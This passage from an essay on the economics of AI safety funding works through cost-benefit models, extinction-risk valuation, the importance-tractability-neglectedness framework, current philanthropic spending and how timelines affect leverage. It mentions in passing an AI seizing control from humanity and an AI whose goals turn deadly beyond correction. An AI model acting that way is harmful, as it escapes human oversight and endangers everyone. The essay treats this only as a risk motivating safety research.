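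The other assumption is how far current consumption exceeds the minimum people need to survive. The published results imply that it is about 47,000 times that minimum. At that level, people already have nearly everything that consumption can give them, so growth adds little and survival is worth giving up almost any amount of consumption. If current consumption were 100 times the minimum, the tolerable risk under the same equations would rise from 0.28% to about 6%, and the smallest sacrifice for avoiding the two 1% risks would fall from 12% of consumption to about 6%.

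Even 6% of all consumption is an enormous sum. But Growiec and Prettner's figures are the most that humanity should pay for complete safety, and their model does not cover whether anyone can supply it. Research that removed a tenth of the risk would be worth far less.

### An ordinary cost-benefit test

Shulman and Thornley ask a less ambitious question, whether the US government should fund a list of specific measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters under its normal rules. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. They use Toby Ord's estimates for the next century (10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war) to calculate a risk of about 1.85% in the next decade. This gives the average American roughly a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

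The measures would cost less than $400 billion over the decade, and Shulman and Thornley expect them to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since some people might survive a catastrophe, each American's risk of dying in one falls by 0.055 percentage points, which saves 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure that the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume that the government pays the full cost at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years. Discounted at 7% a year, the benefit is worth $646 billion, still well above the cost.

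About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley think a 0.5-point reduction is more likely. With that reduction, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is more than twenty times the cost.

Shulman and Thornley defend the 0.1-point reduction with a thought experiment. They imagine a vast number of worlds that are like ours as far as anyone can tell, and they think the measures would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. This seems plausible, but it is a judgment, and it covers all the measures together. Most of the money would go to preventing pandemics, and AI safety and governance would get at most $10 billion. The overall result could therefore hold even if the AI spending were useless. On the same conservative assumptions, spending $10 billion on AI would pay for itself if it lowered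 the risk of a global catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points, or 1 in 65,000.

Shulman and Thornley wrote the paper mainly to show that governments can justify such spending without *longtermism*, the view that making the far future go well is especially important. They think a government that treated the loss of all future generations as an overwhelming moral loss would have to go much too far. It might, for example, cut pensions and medical care to pay for self-sufficient underground colonies, which voters would not accept.

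They also think that such a government would gain little extra safety, because the most useful measures already pass the ordinary test and each measure leaves less risk for the next one to remove. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered germ starts to spread and a 10% chance that it then destroys humanity, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance, and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone would remove half a percentage point of risk, but adding the other would remove only another quarter of a point.

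A private donor faces a harder test than the US government does. The government values a life at $10 million, but a donor can often save lives abroad for far less. If a malaria charity saves a life for $5,000, a gift of $1 billion would save 200,000 people. To save as many in expectation among the world's 8 billion people, the same gift to AI safety would have to lower the risk of extinction by 1 in 40,000. Under the government's test, a reduction of 1 in 3.4 million would be enough. Spending on AI safety could easily be worthwhile for a government and still be the wrong choice for a donor who cares only about people alive today.

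### What future generations add

Donors who also care about future people have a much stronger reason to give. Suppose humanity could last another million years with 8 billion people alive at any time, each living for 80 years. That makes 100 trillion future lives. If extinction this century would prevent all of them, lowering the risk by one in a billion saves 100,000 lives in expectation. By this reasoning, almost any reduction in the risk is worth more than almost anything else a donor could do. The philosopher David Thorstad calls this conclusion the *astronomical value thesis*.

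Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, points out that the argument is hard to reconcile with another belief its supporters often hold, that the risk is very high. If humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction every century, it probably won't last a million years whatever anyone does now.

The simplest model in *High risk, low reward* makes this precise. Let each century of human life have the same value *v*, and let the risk of extinction in each century be *r*. The expected value of the future is then

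v(1 − r)/r

The future is worth four centuries of human life if the risk is 20% per century, and 999 centuries if it is 0.1%.

Now suppose that someone reduces this century's risk by a fraction *f*, so that *f* = 0.5 halves it. The chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. Survival is worth *v/r*, which covers this century and everything that may follow. The gain is

fr × v/r = fv

Halving a 20% risk is worth exactly as much as halving a 2% risk. The higher risk makes the reduction larger but leaves a shorter future to save, and these two effects cancel out. Removing all of this century's risk is worth only one century of human life.

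Thorstad considers several ways that reducing the risk could still have astronomical value. If value grows linearly, so that the tenth century is ten times as good as the first, cutting this century's risk by 10% is worth half a century at today's value when the risk is 20%, and 50 centuries when it is 0.2%. If value grows with the square of time, the same cut is worth 4.5 and 49,950 centuries. Growth in value therefore increases the worth of reducing risk most when the risk is low. Even an action that cut the risk by 10% in every future century would be worth only five-ninths of a century if the risk starts at 20%.

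A century for 8 billion people is 800 billion years of life. In Thorstad's simplest model, removing 1% of this century's risk is still worth 1% of that, or 8 billion years, equal to 100 million full lives. His argument counts against the claim that reducing the risk is astronomically more important than everything else, but not against the ordinary cost-benefit case for reducing it.

The main reply is that humanity may be in a *time of perils*, when the risk is high but will fall to a very low level if people survive it. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one. Surviving this century is then worth 1,000 centuries, and reducing the risk by a fraction *f* is worth 200*fv*, 200 times as much as in the simplest model. If the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, the figure drops to about 28*fv*, because humanity must also survive the other nine.

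Thorstad considers the time of perils hypothesis the best way to defend the astronomical value thesis but does not find it well supported. One reason to expect such a period is that a superintelligence that shared human goals could help to prevent wars and stop new bioweapons, so one successful transition might make every later century safer. But Growiec and Prettner stress that an AI could begin with good goals and become deadly decades later, when circumstances have changed and nobody can correct it.

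Uncertainty about future risk favours Thorstad's opponents. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it overconfident to be nearly sure either that humanity will survive for a billion years or that it won't. Someone who gives the time of perils in the example only a 5% chance, and otherwise expects a constant 20% risk, should value a reduction at about 11*fv*, since 5% of 200*fv* is 10*fv* and the constant-risk case adds about *fv*. A safe future can therefore dominate the calculation even for someone who thinks it unlikely. How much it dominates depends on the probability it is given, which nobody has a good way to estimate.

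### The objection to tiny probabilities

Many people distrust arguments that multiply a tiny probability by a huge benefit. On the figures above, a project with a one-in-a-billion chance of saving 100 trillion future lives is better than one that is certain to save 50,000 people. Philosophers call the willingness to follow such reasoning *fanaticism*. If the possible benefit were large enough, this reasoning would justify giving up any certain good for a gamble that will almost certainly fail.

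In a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher put the existential risk from AI at 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. People routinely guard against much smaller risks. Dam engineers, for example, spend money to prevent failures with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000. A programme that halves a 2% risk has a 99% chance of making no difference to whether humanity survives, but it can still be worth funding, just as fire insurance can be worth buying even though most homeowners who buy it never have a fire.

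The objection is more troubling when it concerns what the money achieves. By the basic formula, a $1 million grant is worth making if it has at least one chance in 3.4 billion of preventing the extinction of everyone in the United States. That threshold is already tiny, and counting future generations would lower it further.

It makes more sense to judge a programme as a whole, and then ask whether each grant is a good part of it, than to dismiss every grant whose own chance of making a difference is tiny. A funder who ignored chances that small would make none of the 100,000 grants in a $100 billion programme, even if the programme as a whole would clearly reduce the risk. Voting raises the same problem, since a single ballot almost never decides an election.

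Nobody can tell a grant that lowers the risk by one in a billion from one that raises it by the same amount. Higher stakes magnify harm as well as benefit, so a donor needs a separate reason to think the work helps, for example that it has produced a method that makes existing models easier to control.

### Safety spending and delay

AI may also save lives, which affects how much people alive today should value safety. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease, since everyone now alive will otherwise die within decades.

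Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average and that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing, which would give them about 1,400 years. Launching it at once would then increase life expectancy even if it had a 97% chance of killing everyone, because 3% of 1,400 is slightly more than 40. This result depends on the cure for ageing. If superintelligence only increased the remaining years from 40 to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

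The choice is usually about when to launch, so Bostrom adds safety research that lowers the risk by a constant percentage each year. Waiting makes the launch safer, but people die while they wait, at a rate of 2.5% a year in the model. The best time to launch is when waiting a little longer would no longer reduce the risk enough to make up for those deaths. The waiting times below come from the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the other two results follow from its equations.

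| Initial risk | Yearly fall in risk | Best wait | Risk at launch | Expected years of life per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 19% | 1,121 |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 3% | 1,271 |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 19% | 910 |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 3% | 1,231 |

Bostrom's paper is about delay, but its model also gives a value for faster safety research. If the initial risk is 50%, launching at once gives people 700 expected years of life. Waiting for the best moment raises this to 910 if safety research lowers the risk by 10% a year, and to 1,231 if it lowers the risk by 50% a year. The faster research therefore adds 321 years, more than the 210 gained by waiting at the slower rate.

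Faster safety research can shorten the best delay or lengthen it. With an initial risk of 50%, a fivefold speedup cuts the wait from 9.4 years to 3.9, because the work is finished sooner. With an initial risk of 20%, it extends the wait from 8 months to 2.6 years, because each month of waiting now reduces the risk more. So people who want superintelligence early have as much reason to pay for safety research as people who want to postpone it. Bostrom does not estimate whether money could speed up the research that much.

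The model counts only people alive today. Bostrom notes that if future generations count too, even very long delays can be right as long as they lower the risk. He also treats the launch date as something one person could choose. In practice, a badly designed pause might move AI development to the military or less careful countries. Paying for safety research avoids many of these problems because it does not require anyone to stop developing AI.

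In a more detailed version of the model, safety research goes fastest just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence but before they release it widely, because researchers can then study the system itself. Bostrom often finds that a pause of a few months or years is best at that point. Such a pause is worth much less without enough trained researchers, who would need funding well before it began.

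## Importance, tractability and neglectedness when the threat may be far off

Even if donors know how much reducing extinction risk is worth, they still have to estimate how much another dollar would reduce it. That depends on how hard the problem is and how much other people already spend on it. Effective altruists usually combine these considerations in the importance, tractability and neglectedness (ITN) framework. The case for AI safety depends on this framework most when timelines are long, because advocates then can't appeal to an emergency when comparing AI safety with other good causes.

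### The formula

The framework began at GiveWell Labs, a research project that later became Open Philanthropy and then Coefficient Giving. In *Refining the Goals of GiveWell Labs*, Karnofsky (2013) explained why its staff had moved from comparing charities and projects to comparing whole causes. They found it very hard to judge a project without knowing its field, including who else was funding similar work. For each cause, they asked what the problem was, what people could do about it, and who was already working on it. They wanted causes that received unusually little philanthropic money for their importance and tractability.

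Karnofsky gave no formula. Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, derived one for research, and 80,000 Hours later presented a general version. According to EA Forum's *ITN framework*, Cotton-Barratt developed that version too. It defines the factors as follows:

importance = good done ÷ share of the problem solved

tractability = share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources

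neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

If we multiply importance, tractability and neglectedness, the share of the problem solved and the percentage increase in resources cancel, because each appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator. This leaves the good done per extra dollar, which is the marginal value a donor wants to know.

Suppose AI has a 10% chance of killing all 8 billion people, so that solving the whole problem would save 800 million lives in expectation. Suppose also that AI safety has a budget of $1 billion, and that doubling it would remove 1% of the risk. Importance is then 8 million lives for each percent of the problem solved, tractability is 1% of the problem for a 100% increase in resources, and neglectedness is a 100% increase for $1 billion. Multiplying the three gives 8 million lives for $1 billion, or $125 a life.

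If doubling the AI safety budget removed 1% of the risk, saving a life would cost about $125, far below the $5,000 at which a malaria charity might save one. But the 1% is a guess, and if doubling the budget removed only 0.025% of the risk, saving a life would cost $5,000 here too.

### Why the next dollar is worth 1/R

The formula holds for any problem, because it only multiplies and divides by the same quantities. Predicting how the value of a dollar changes as funding grows takes a further assumption about returns. The usual one is that they are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of resources solves the same share of the problem. If *S* is the share solved and *R* is the money already going to the problem, then

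S = a + k ln R

where *a* and *k* are constants. The next dollar solves an extra share equal to the slope of this curve, *k/R*. If solving the whole problem is worth *V*, the next dollar is worth

V × k × 1/R

Here *V* is importance, *k* is tractability and 1/*R* is neglectedness, since adding one dollar to *R* dollars increases spending by a fraction 1/*R*. A dollar does half as much good in a field with twice as much money. In the example, saving a life costs $87 at the start of the second billion and $173 at the end, with an average of $125.

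One reason to expect logarithmic returns is uncertainty about how hard a problem is. If the cost of solving it is as likely to lie between $10 million and $20 million as between $1 billion and $2 billion, each doubling of spending has the same chance of reaching the solution. In a later essay, Cotton-Barratt extends the idea to fields with many problems, where people tend to take the cheapest opportunities first. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher had already observed that first-rate scientific discoveries come at a steady rate while the resources for science grow exponentially, which is what logarithmic returns would produce. New drug approvals in the United States show the same pattern, though it is unclear how much of it comes from using up the easy discoveries.

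The rule is an approximation, and it is least accurate at the start and end of a field. Cotton-Barratt cites a study which found that the number of leading contributors grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with its square root in young ones. Open Philanthropy has also used a curve that flattens more slowly. *Pareto-distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* notes that in 2021 it modelled giving through GiveWell, which recommends mainly global health charities, on the assumption that the value of a dollar falls in proportion to *R* to the power 0.375.

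The choice of curve decides how much a rise in funding should worry a donor.

| Change | The value of the next dollar falls by a factor of |
|---|---|
| Probability of the threat falls from 50% to 10% | 5 |
| Funding rises tenfold, logarithmic returns | 10 |
| Funding rises tenfold, square-root returns | 3.2 |
| Funding rises tenfold, Open Philanthropy's curve for GiveWell | 2.4 |
| A doubling of funding solves 1% of the problem instead of 10% | 10 |

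With logarithmic returns, a donor should care more about a tenfold rise in funding than about whether the threat has a 50% or a 10% chance of being real. Funding can grow a hundredfold or more, while the probability, which forecasters argue about at length, cannot exceed 100%.

### If AGI is decades away

Colbourn's case for spending even if AGI is decades away rests on the problem's importance alone. Coefficient Giving began funding AI safety on similar grounds about ten years ago. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith (2026) in the interview *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that the staff thought AI had a low probability of shaping the whole future but deserved attention because the outcome would be so large.

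Long timelines reduce the importance of AI safety less than one might expect. Suppose AGI has a 0.5% chance of arriving each year. It then has a 9.5% chance of arriving within 20 years and a 31% chance of arriving by 2100. If AGI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, the risk of extinction by 2100 is 3.1%, compared with 10% for someone who is certain that AGI is coming this century. In the example, the cost of saving a life rises from $125 to about $400, which still compares well with malaria prevention.

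This calculation counts people not yet born. More than two-thirds of the danger falls after 2046, and most people alive now will have died by 2090. So a donor who cares only about people alive today has much less reason to pay for protection against a distant threat.

A problem's importance is not enough reason to fund it, even for donors who count everyone. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives the example of ageing, which causes almost two-thirds of the world's ill health and which only a tiny number of institutes try to prevent. Many scientists think prevention is very hard, which is a strong reason not to work on it now. Childhood vaccination is important and extremely effective, but governments and large foundations already pay for it, so another donor is less likely to find a good opportunity there.

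If AI safety does well on all three factors, a dollar spent on it does a lot of good, but a donor doesn't have to spend that dollar this year. A grant that saves a life for $400 now might save one for the same amount next year. The framework compares problems at a single moment and leaves out what a donor gains or loses by waiting. 80,000 Hours also acknowledges that it has no general way to account for money that other people will spend later, and a distant threat gives them decades to spend it.

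### What people spend on AI safety

Coefficient Giving publishes the clearest figures. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

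These figures are commitments, some covering several years. For example, Coefficient Giving's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. The recipients will therefore spend less than $1 billion of the money in 2026.

Older estimates are now badly out of date. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) put worldwide spending in 2024 at just over $100 million, which is less than Coefficient Giving alone committed that year. The post compared this figure with Jones's estimate of the best level of spending and concluded that the United States should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times as much. If current spending is instead taken to be $1 billion, the same comparison gives a factor of 290 to 1,500. Jones's equations also overstate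 the best level.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture who studies groups concerned with AI risk, found that a few donors have together put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing existential risk from AI (Fortune, 2025). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, cited her research when arguing that public distrust of AI is manufactured. Her total covers gifts made over many years, and the groups she documents include campaigners for strict regulation or a moratorium as well as think tanks. One of the donors is Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Coefficient Giving's grants, so adding her total to Coefficient Giving's figures would count some of the money twice.

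Governments in the United States, Britain and other countries also fund AI safety institutes. Berger told Smith that these institutes have had trouble keeping staff, and sees a large role for philanthropy in building expertise before governments are ready to regulate.

Nobody has a reliable total for what AI companies themselves spend on safety, partly because it is hard to decide what to count. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it both safer and easier to sell. 80,000 Hours usually leaves such indirect work out of *R* and lowers its estimate of tractability to compensate. If donors spend $1 billion and companies spend $4 billion on equally useful work, doubling the donors' money raises the total by only 20%. With logarithmic returns, that solves about a quarter as much of the problem as doubling the total would. Ignoring the companies' spending while still assuming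 the full effect of a doubling makes the next dollar look five times as valuable as it is.

The companies spend far more on building AI. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of up to about $740 billion in 2026, according to Fortune's October 2026 article *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*. That is about 740 times what Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI safety. This ratio does not appear in the formula, though it is often the first thing people mention when they call the field neglected. The value of an extra dollar for safety depends on how much money already goes to safety, and spending on data centres matters only if it makes the risk larger or harder to reduce.

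### How much money may be coming

Berger's projection of $40 billion a year is the largest figure in the debate and the easiest to misread. It covers giving to every cause, including health, education and the arts. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe had estimated that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Berger told Smith that the new donors would give away roughly $40 billion a year if they spent 10% of their assets annually, as Ransohoff's model assumed. Stan (2026) points out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the projection depends on the listings and that nobody has committed the money.

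The new donors may also give more slowly. Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* predicts that they will behave much like earlier donors, with payout rates nearer the low end of the range than the high end. At a 5% payout rate, $370 billion would produce $18.5 billion in giving a year.

If a tenth of the projected $40 billion went to AI safety, the field would gain $4 billion a year. The table shows how much it would cost to save a life at different levels of funding if each doubling of the budget removed 1% of the risk.

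| Budget for AI safety | Cost per life, 10% risk of extinction | Cost per life, 3.1% risk |
|---|---|---|
| $168 million | $21 | $68 |
| $1 billion | $125 | $400 |
| $4 billion | $500 | $1,600 |
| $40 billion | $5,000 | $16,000 |

On these assumptions, a donor who thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction should prefer AI safety to malaria prevention until the field has about $40 billion in funding. With long timelines and a 3.1% risk, the threshold is about $12 billion. Both figures fall proportionally if doubling the funding removes a smaller share of the risk.

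### Whether the field is still neglected

Coefficient Giving's commitments grew about sixfold in two years. If the whole field grew as fast and returns are logarithmic, the next dollar does a sixth as much good as it did in 2024. A fall in the probability of the threat from 50% to about 8% would have reduced its value by the same factor. The case for funding this work was therefore much stronger a decade ago, when few people funded it, than it is now.

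Money may no longer be the field's scarcest resource. Coefficient Giving says its own staff time is the main limit on its impact, and thinks there are more promising projects than people to work on them. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* describes Ransohoff's essay as a warning that the new money will arrive faster than anyone can currently absorb it. If so, a grant may sit in a bank account or displace another grant, regardless of the value the formula assigns it.

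But $1 billion is still small compared with spending on other large problems. 80,000 Hours puts annual spending on global health at about $300 billion. Americans gave $617.2 billion to charity in 2025, according to Fortune (2026), and Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments for 2026 equal about 0.16% of that.

Some parts of the field also have far less money than others. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, published by Coefficient Giving, argues that the organisation's largest funding partner, Good Ventures, is poorly placed to support certain areas and organisations. Coefficient Giving says it can typically recommend grants to outside donors that are two to five times as cost-effective as the next AI safety grant Good Ventures would make. The claim comes from an organisation that wants more donors, but such gaps have ordinary causes. For example, American charities that receive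 tax-deductible gifts may do only limited lobbying and may not support political candidates, so money for research institutes cannot easily pay for political work.

A gap of two to five times would offset much of the sixfold growth in funding, but only for a donor who gives to the neglected parts. 80,000 Hours also warns against defining a problem broadly when assessing importance and narrowly when assessing neglectedness. For example, a donor might credit research on one kind of alignment with the value of removing all risk from AI, but count only the few million dollars that go to that research. This would greatly overstate the value of donating, because the research could never remove most of the risk.

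Neglect must also have a bad cause to create an opportunity. It creates none if governments and companies avoid a problem because they know that nothing works. One bad cause is that other people do not value the benefit. 80,000 Hours argues that someone who cares about an outcome ten times as much as the average person should expect to do ten times as much good, by their own values, by working on it. This argument applies to AI safety to the extent that the benefits go to future generations, whose interests 80,000 Hours thinks society greatly undervalues. It applies less if the danger is a few years away, since voters and company executives would then be protecting themselves.

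### Guessing tractability

80,000 Hours says tractability is usually the hardest factor to estimate, because it requires predicting the future. In some fields, people can measure it from past progress. In Cotton-Barratt's medical example, research budgets grow by 3% a year and the research adds six months of healthy life every decade, so each 3% increase adds about 0.6 months. AI safety has no comparable record, because nobody can observe how much a decade of work has reduced the chance of extinction.

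Kwa (2022), in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, argues that a donor can manage without such a record. Kwa starts from a baseline in which doubling the resources has a 10% chance of solving the problem. With logarithmic returns, a problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, to reach that 10% chance. Kwa thinks humanity could do far better with a thousand times the resources, even on a project as hard as colonizing Mars. A problem ten times more tractable than the baseline would almost certainly be solved by a single doubling, and such opportunities are rare among problems that are also large and neglected. Kwa concludes that for most problems, the chance that a doubling solves them is between 1% and 100%, a hundredfold range, whereas the scoring system at 80,000 Hours allows a ten-thousandfold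 range.

If Kwa is right, AI safety passes easily. The example used a tractability of 1% per doubling, the bottom of the range, and still gave a cost of $125 a life. At the baseline of 10%, the cost would be $12.50. Importance and neglectedness would then decide most comparisons between causes, because they vary far more than tractability does.

But Kwa allows exceptions for problems that are impossible to solve even in theory or that nobody knows how to approach, and AI safety may be one of these. Kwa quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming, who said that physicists at Bell Labs never worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity because they had no way to begin. In the comments on the post, one reader cited the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations in the field, as seeing no promising approach to the core problem of AI risk. Another cited Luke Muehlhauser,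 a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, as saying that almost all the AI governance projects he examined were as likely to do harm as good.

Failed attempts are also evidence of how tractable a problem is. Kwa's readers discussed a student who has spent 100 hours on a mathematics problem without solving it. Kwa's side of the argument is that another 100 hours should have at least a 1% chance of success, since the student might find a trick. One reader answered that a student who has already tried every available method could reasonably put the chance lower. Alignment researchers are probably better placed than that student, because they can invent new methods and have more capable AI systems to study each year. Still, people who think every approach to the core problem has failed so far have grounds to put the chance of success below 1%.

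The case for spending depends heavily on how much risk the work removes. If doubling the budget removes 0.01% of the risk, saving a life costs $12,500 and malaria prevention is the better choice. If the work is as likely to raise the risk as to lower it, the expected benefit is zero, however neglected the field is. Kwa's argument shows that a low figure needs a specific justification, and several people in the field have offered one.

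Staff at 80,000 Hours become reasonably confident that one problem is better to work on than another only when their scores differ by four points, a factor of 100. In the example, AI safety is 40 times as cost-effective as malaria prevention, so by that standard the comparison is still uncertain.

### Returns that rise before they fall

Assuming logarithmic returns overstates the value of the first dollars in a field. If *R* is $1,000 instead of $1 billion, the formula makes the next dollar a million times as valuable, and the value grows without limit as *R* approaches zero. But the first dollar often achieves nothing, because there is no organisation to receive it. One of Kwa's readers looked into helping people adapt to extreme heat and rejected it as a cause for donors because they found no organisations working on it.

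Some problems also have a known minimum cost. Another reader gave the example of producing a Covid vaccine and distributing it to billions of people. Raising spending from $1 million to $2 million could not have achieved this, but raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion might well have. Logarithmic returns are a starting assumption for people who know very little about a problem, so someone who knows roughly what a solution costs should use that knowledge. Kwa gives a simpler exception, a pile of rubbish that people can pay to have hauled away. Each truckload costs about the same to remove, so the next dollar does as much good as the last one.

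80,000 Hours thinks that diminishing returns are the norm for whole problems and that increasing returns are more common inside single organisations. A research group that grows from two people to four, for instance, may get more than twice as much done because its members can specialise. AI safety as a whole can probably now put new money to use, but a new branch of it may not be able to. For problems with constant or increasing returns, Will MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder have proposed a version of the framework that replaces neglectedness with a factor for how existing work changes the value of further work. Where existing work makes further work more productive, for example by training people who can supervise others, giving to a crowded field can do more good than giving to an empty one.

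### Factors that depend on one another

The formula defines tractability as the share of the problem that an extra dollar solves, multiplied by *R*, the number of dollars already there. Tractability and neglectedness can therefore be estimated separately only when returns are logarithmic, because *R* then cancels and leaves the constant *k*. With any other curve, a change in funding changes tractability too, and a donor who adjusts only neglectedness will get the wrong answer.

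Neglectedness and tractability are also linked by how people choose what to work on. Funders avoid problems that look hopeless, so a neglected problem is more likely than average to be intractable. A donor who assumes a neglected problem is as tractable as any other ignores this evidence.

*Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours gives neglectedness too much weight. *tlevin's quick takes* goes further and calls the concept a disaster for effective altruism, while admitting to exaggeration. On this view, the amount of money in a field is only a clue to whether more would help. It may be useful for scanning thousands of possible causes, but someone seriously considering one should look directly at what the next dollar would do.

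For AI safety, that means asking what another $100 million would pay for and how much each project would reduce the risk. Coefficient Giving's staff already do part of this when they rank grants, and they expect to keep turning down many proposals, including good ones. A funder can use such a ranking to choose the next safety project without estimating the field's total budget. To compare that project with buying malaria nets, the funder would also need to estimate how much it lowers the chance of extinction.

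## Whether effort counts for more if the threat is near

How much a project lowers the chance of extinction depends partly on when the threat arrives. A two-year research programme achieves nothing if humanity passes the point of no return next year. If the threat is twenty years away, the programme will finish in time, but many other people may do the same work before anyone needs it.

*Leverage* is the expected impact of a unit of effort, on the assumption that a given timeline is the true one. It is separate from the probability of that timeline, and the weight a scenario deserves in a donor's plans is the product of the two:

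weight = probability × leverage

Suppose a donor thinks the threat has a 20% chance of being near and an 80% chance of being distant, and a grant would do five times as much good if the threat is near. The near scenario has a weight of 0.2 × 5 = 1, and the distant one has a weight of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The donor should plan slightly more for the near threat, although it is only a quarter as likely. In *What timelines to act on*, Oscar Delaney points out that people have paid far more attention to the probabilities than to leverage, which is how much good a grant would do in each scenario.

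### Fewer people to share the work

If AI becomes an existential threat in 2028, only work done before then can help. If it becomes one in 2045, everyone who joins the field in the meantime can contribute too. With logarithmic returns, the next unit of work is worth 1/*R*, where *R* now stands for all the work that anyone does before the deadline. An earlier deadline makes *R* smaller, so each unit counts for more.

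Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, built a model on this idea. It compares work that helps if AI arrives "soon", within 20 years, with work that helps if it arrives "later", in 20 to 70 years:

value of soon work ÷ value of later work = (p_soon/p_later) × (n_soon/n_later) × (r_later/r_soon)

Here *p* is the probability of the scenario, *n* is how relevant today's work will be, and *r* is the total work the problem will receive before the deadline. Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford estimated each ratio, and the medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Their product is 3.3, so work on the soon scenario was about three times as valuable, even though the researchers considered that scenario much less likely.

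The result ranges from 0.12 when the lowest answers are multiplied to 153 when the highest are. The probabilities have also changed since 2015. Many forecasters now think AGI will probably arrive before 2035, which was the cutoff for "soon". If the two periods were equally likely and the other medians still held, work aimed at the earlier period would be 15 times as valuable as work aimed at the later one. But those medians may be out of date too, because far more money goes to AI safety now than in 2015.

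### Whether a higher risk means more leverage

Many people also expect the risk of an *AI takeover*, in which AI systems seize control from humanity, to be higher if AI arrives soon. Delaney calls the resulting argument for focusing on short timelines "firefighting". Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI arrives soon, with a 30% risk of takeover, and an 80% chance that it arrives later, with a 5% risk. The early scenario contributes 6 percentage points of risk and the later one 4, so most of the danger comes from the less likely scenario.

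Delaney also gives an opposing argument, "playing to your outs". Someone who thinks humanity is almost certainly doomed if AI comes soon should focus on scenarios in which it comes later, where there is still a chance of success.

Both arguments follow from one assumption, that each unit of work multiplies the odds of survival by the same factor. If *s* is the chance of survival, a small amount of work then raises it in proportion to

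s(1 − s)

This expression is largest when the chance of survival is 50% and approaches zero as either outcome becomes certain. With a 70% chance of survival if AI comes soon and 95% if it comes later, work has 4.4 times as much effect in the early scenario. For a pessimist who puts those chances at 2% and 30%, work has about 11 times as much effect in the later scenario. A higher risk of takeover therefore increases leverage only up to a point. Christiano estimates a 50% chance of disaster if developers press ahead, which is the level at which effort would count for most.

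Two of Delaney's other reasons for acting on short timelines don't depend on the level of risk. People can predict the next two years better than the next twenty, so those who plan for short timelines are less likely to work on the wrong problem. It is also easier to switch from short-term plans to long-term ones than the other way round, because a long timeline leaves time to change course. Building a community of researchers is an exception, because it takes too long to leave until the end.

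### What more time adds

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord argued that most research on specific risks should wait because people are "nearsighted" about time. Someone who spends a decade on AI safety may find out afterwards that another risk was more important, that regulation mattered more than research, or that the AI industry would have done the work anyway. Ord thought early research could easily have less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

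Other kinds of work are worth more if they come early. Changing a movement's direction prevents more wasted effort the sooner it happens. Early training is useful for more years, and recruits can recruit others, so an early hour of movement building might produce a hundred hours of later work. Ord guessed that such work could be ten times as valuable early on. Some research also has to start early because each stage depends on the one before, but Ord was least certain about this effect.

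Ord recommended spending the decade to 2024 mainly on growth and direction, with more research on specific risks after that. He assumed that most of the risk from AI was then 25 to 35 years away. Even on that schedule, the emphasis should already have moved towards research. If the threat is one or two years away, recruits will have almost no time to recruit anyone else, and there is much less doubt about what kind of AI will be dangerous.

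Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes that the work on each problem grows exponentially and that new work comes from existing work, so adding 1% to the total today still leaves it 1% higher at the deadline. With logarithmic returns, that increase is worth the same whenever the deadline comes. A unit of work is then worth more on whichever problem has received less work so far, because it adds a larger percentage.

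The researchers' median estimate was that the later problem had received three times as much work as the soon one. A unit of work on the soon problem would therefore do three times as much good if that scenario came about. Multiplying by the probability ratio of 0.22 gives 0.66, so work on the later problem was about one and a half times as valuable as work on the soon one. Cotton-Barratt expects the truth to lie between the two models.

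Delaney adds that many people in AI safety are early in their careers and will have more influence in ten years. A later US government might also be more willing to regulate AI than the Trump administration.

### Forethought's three scenarios

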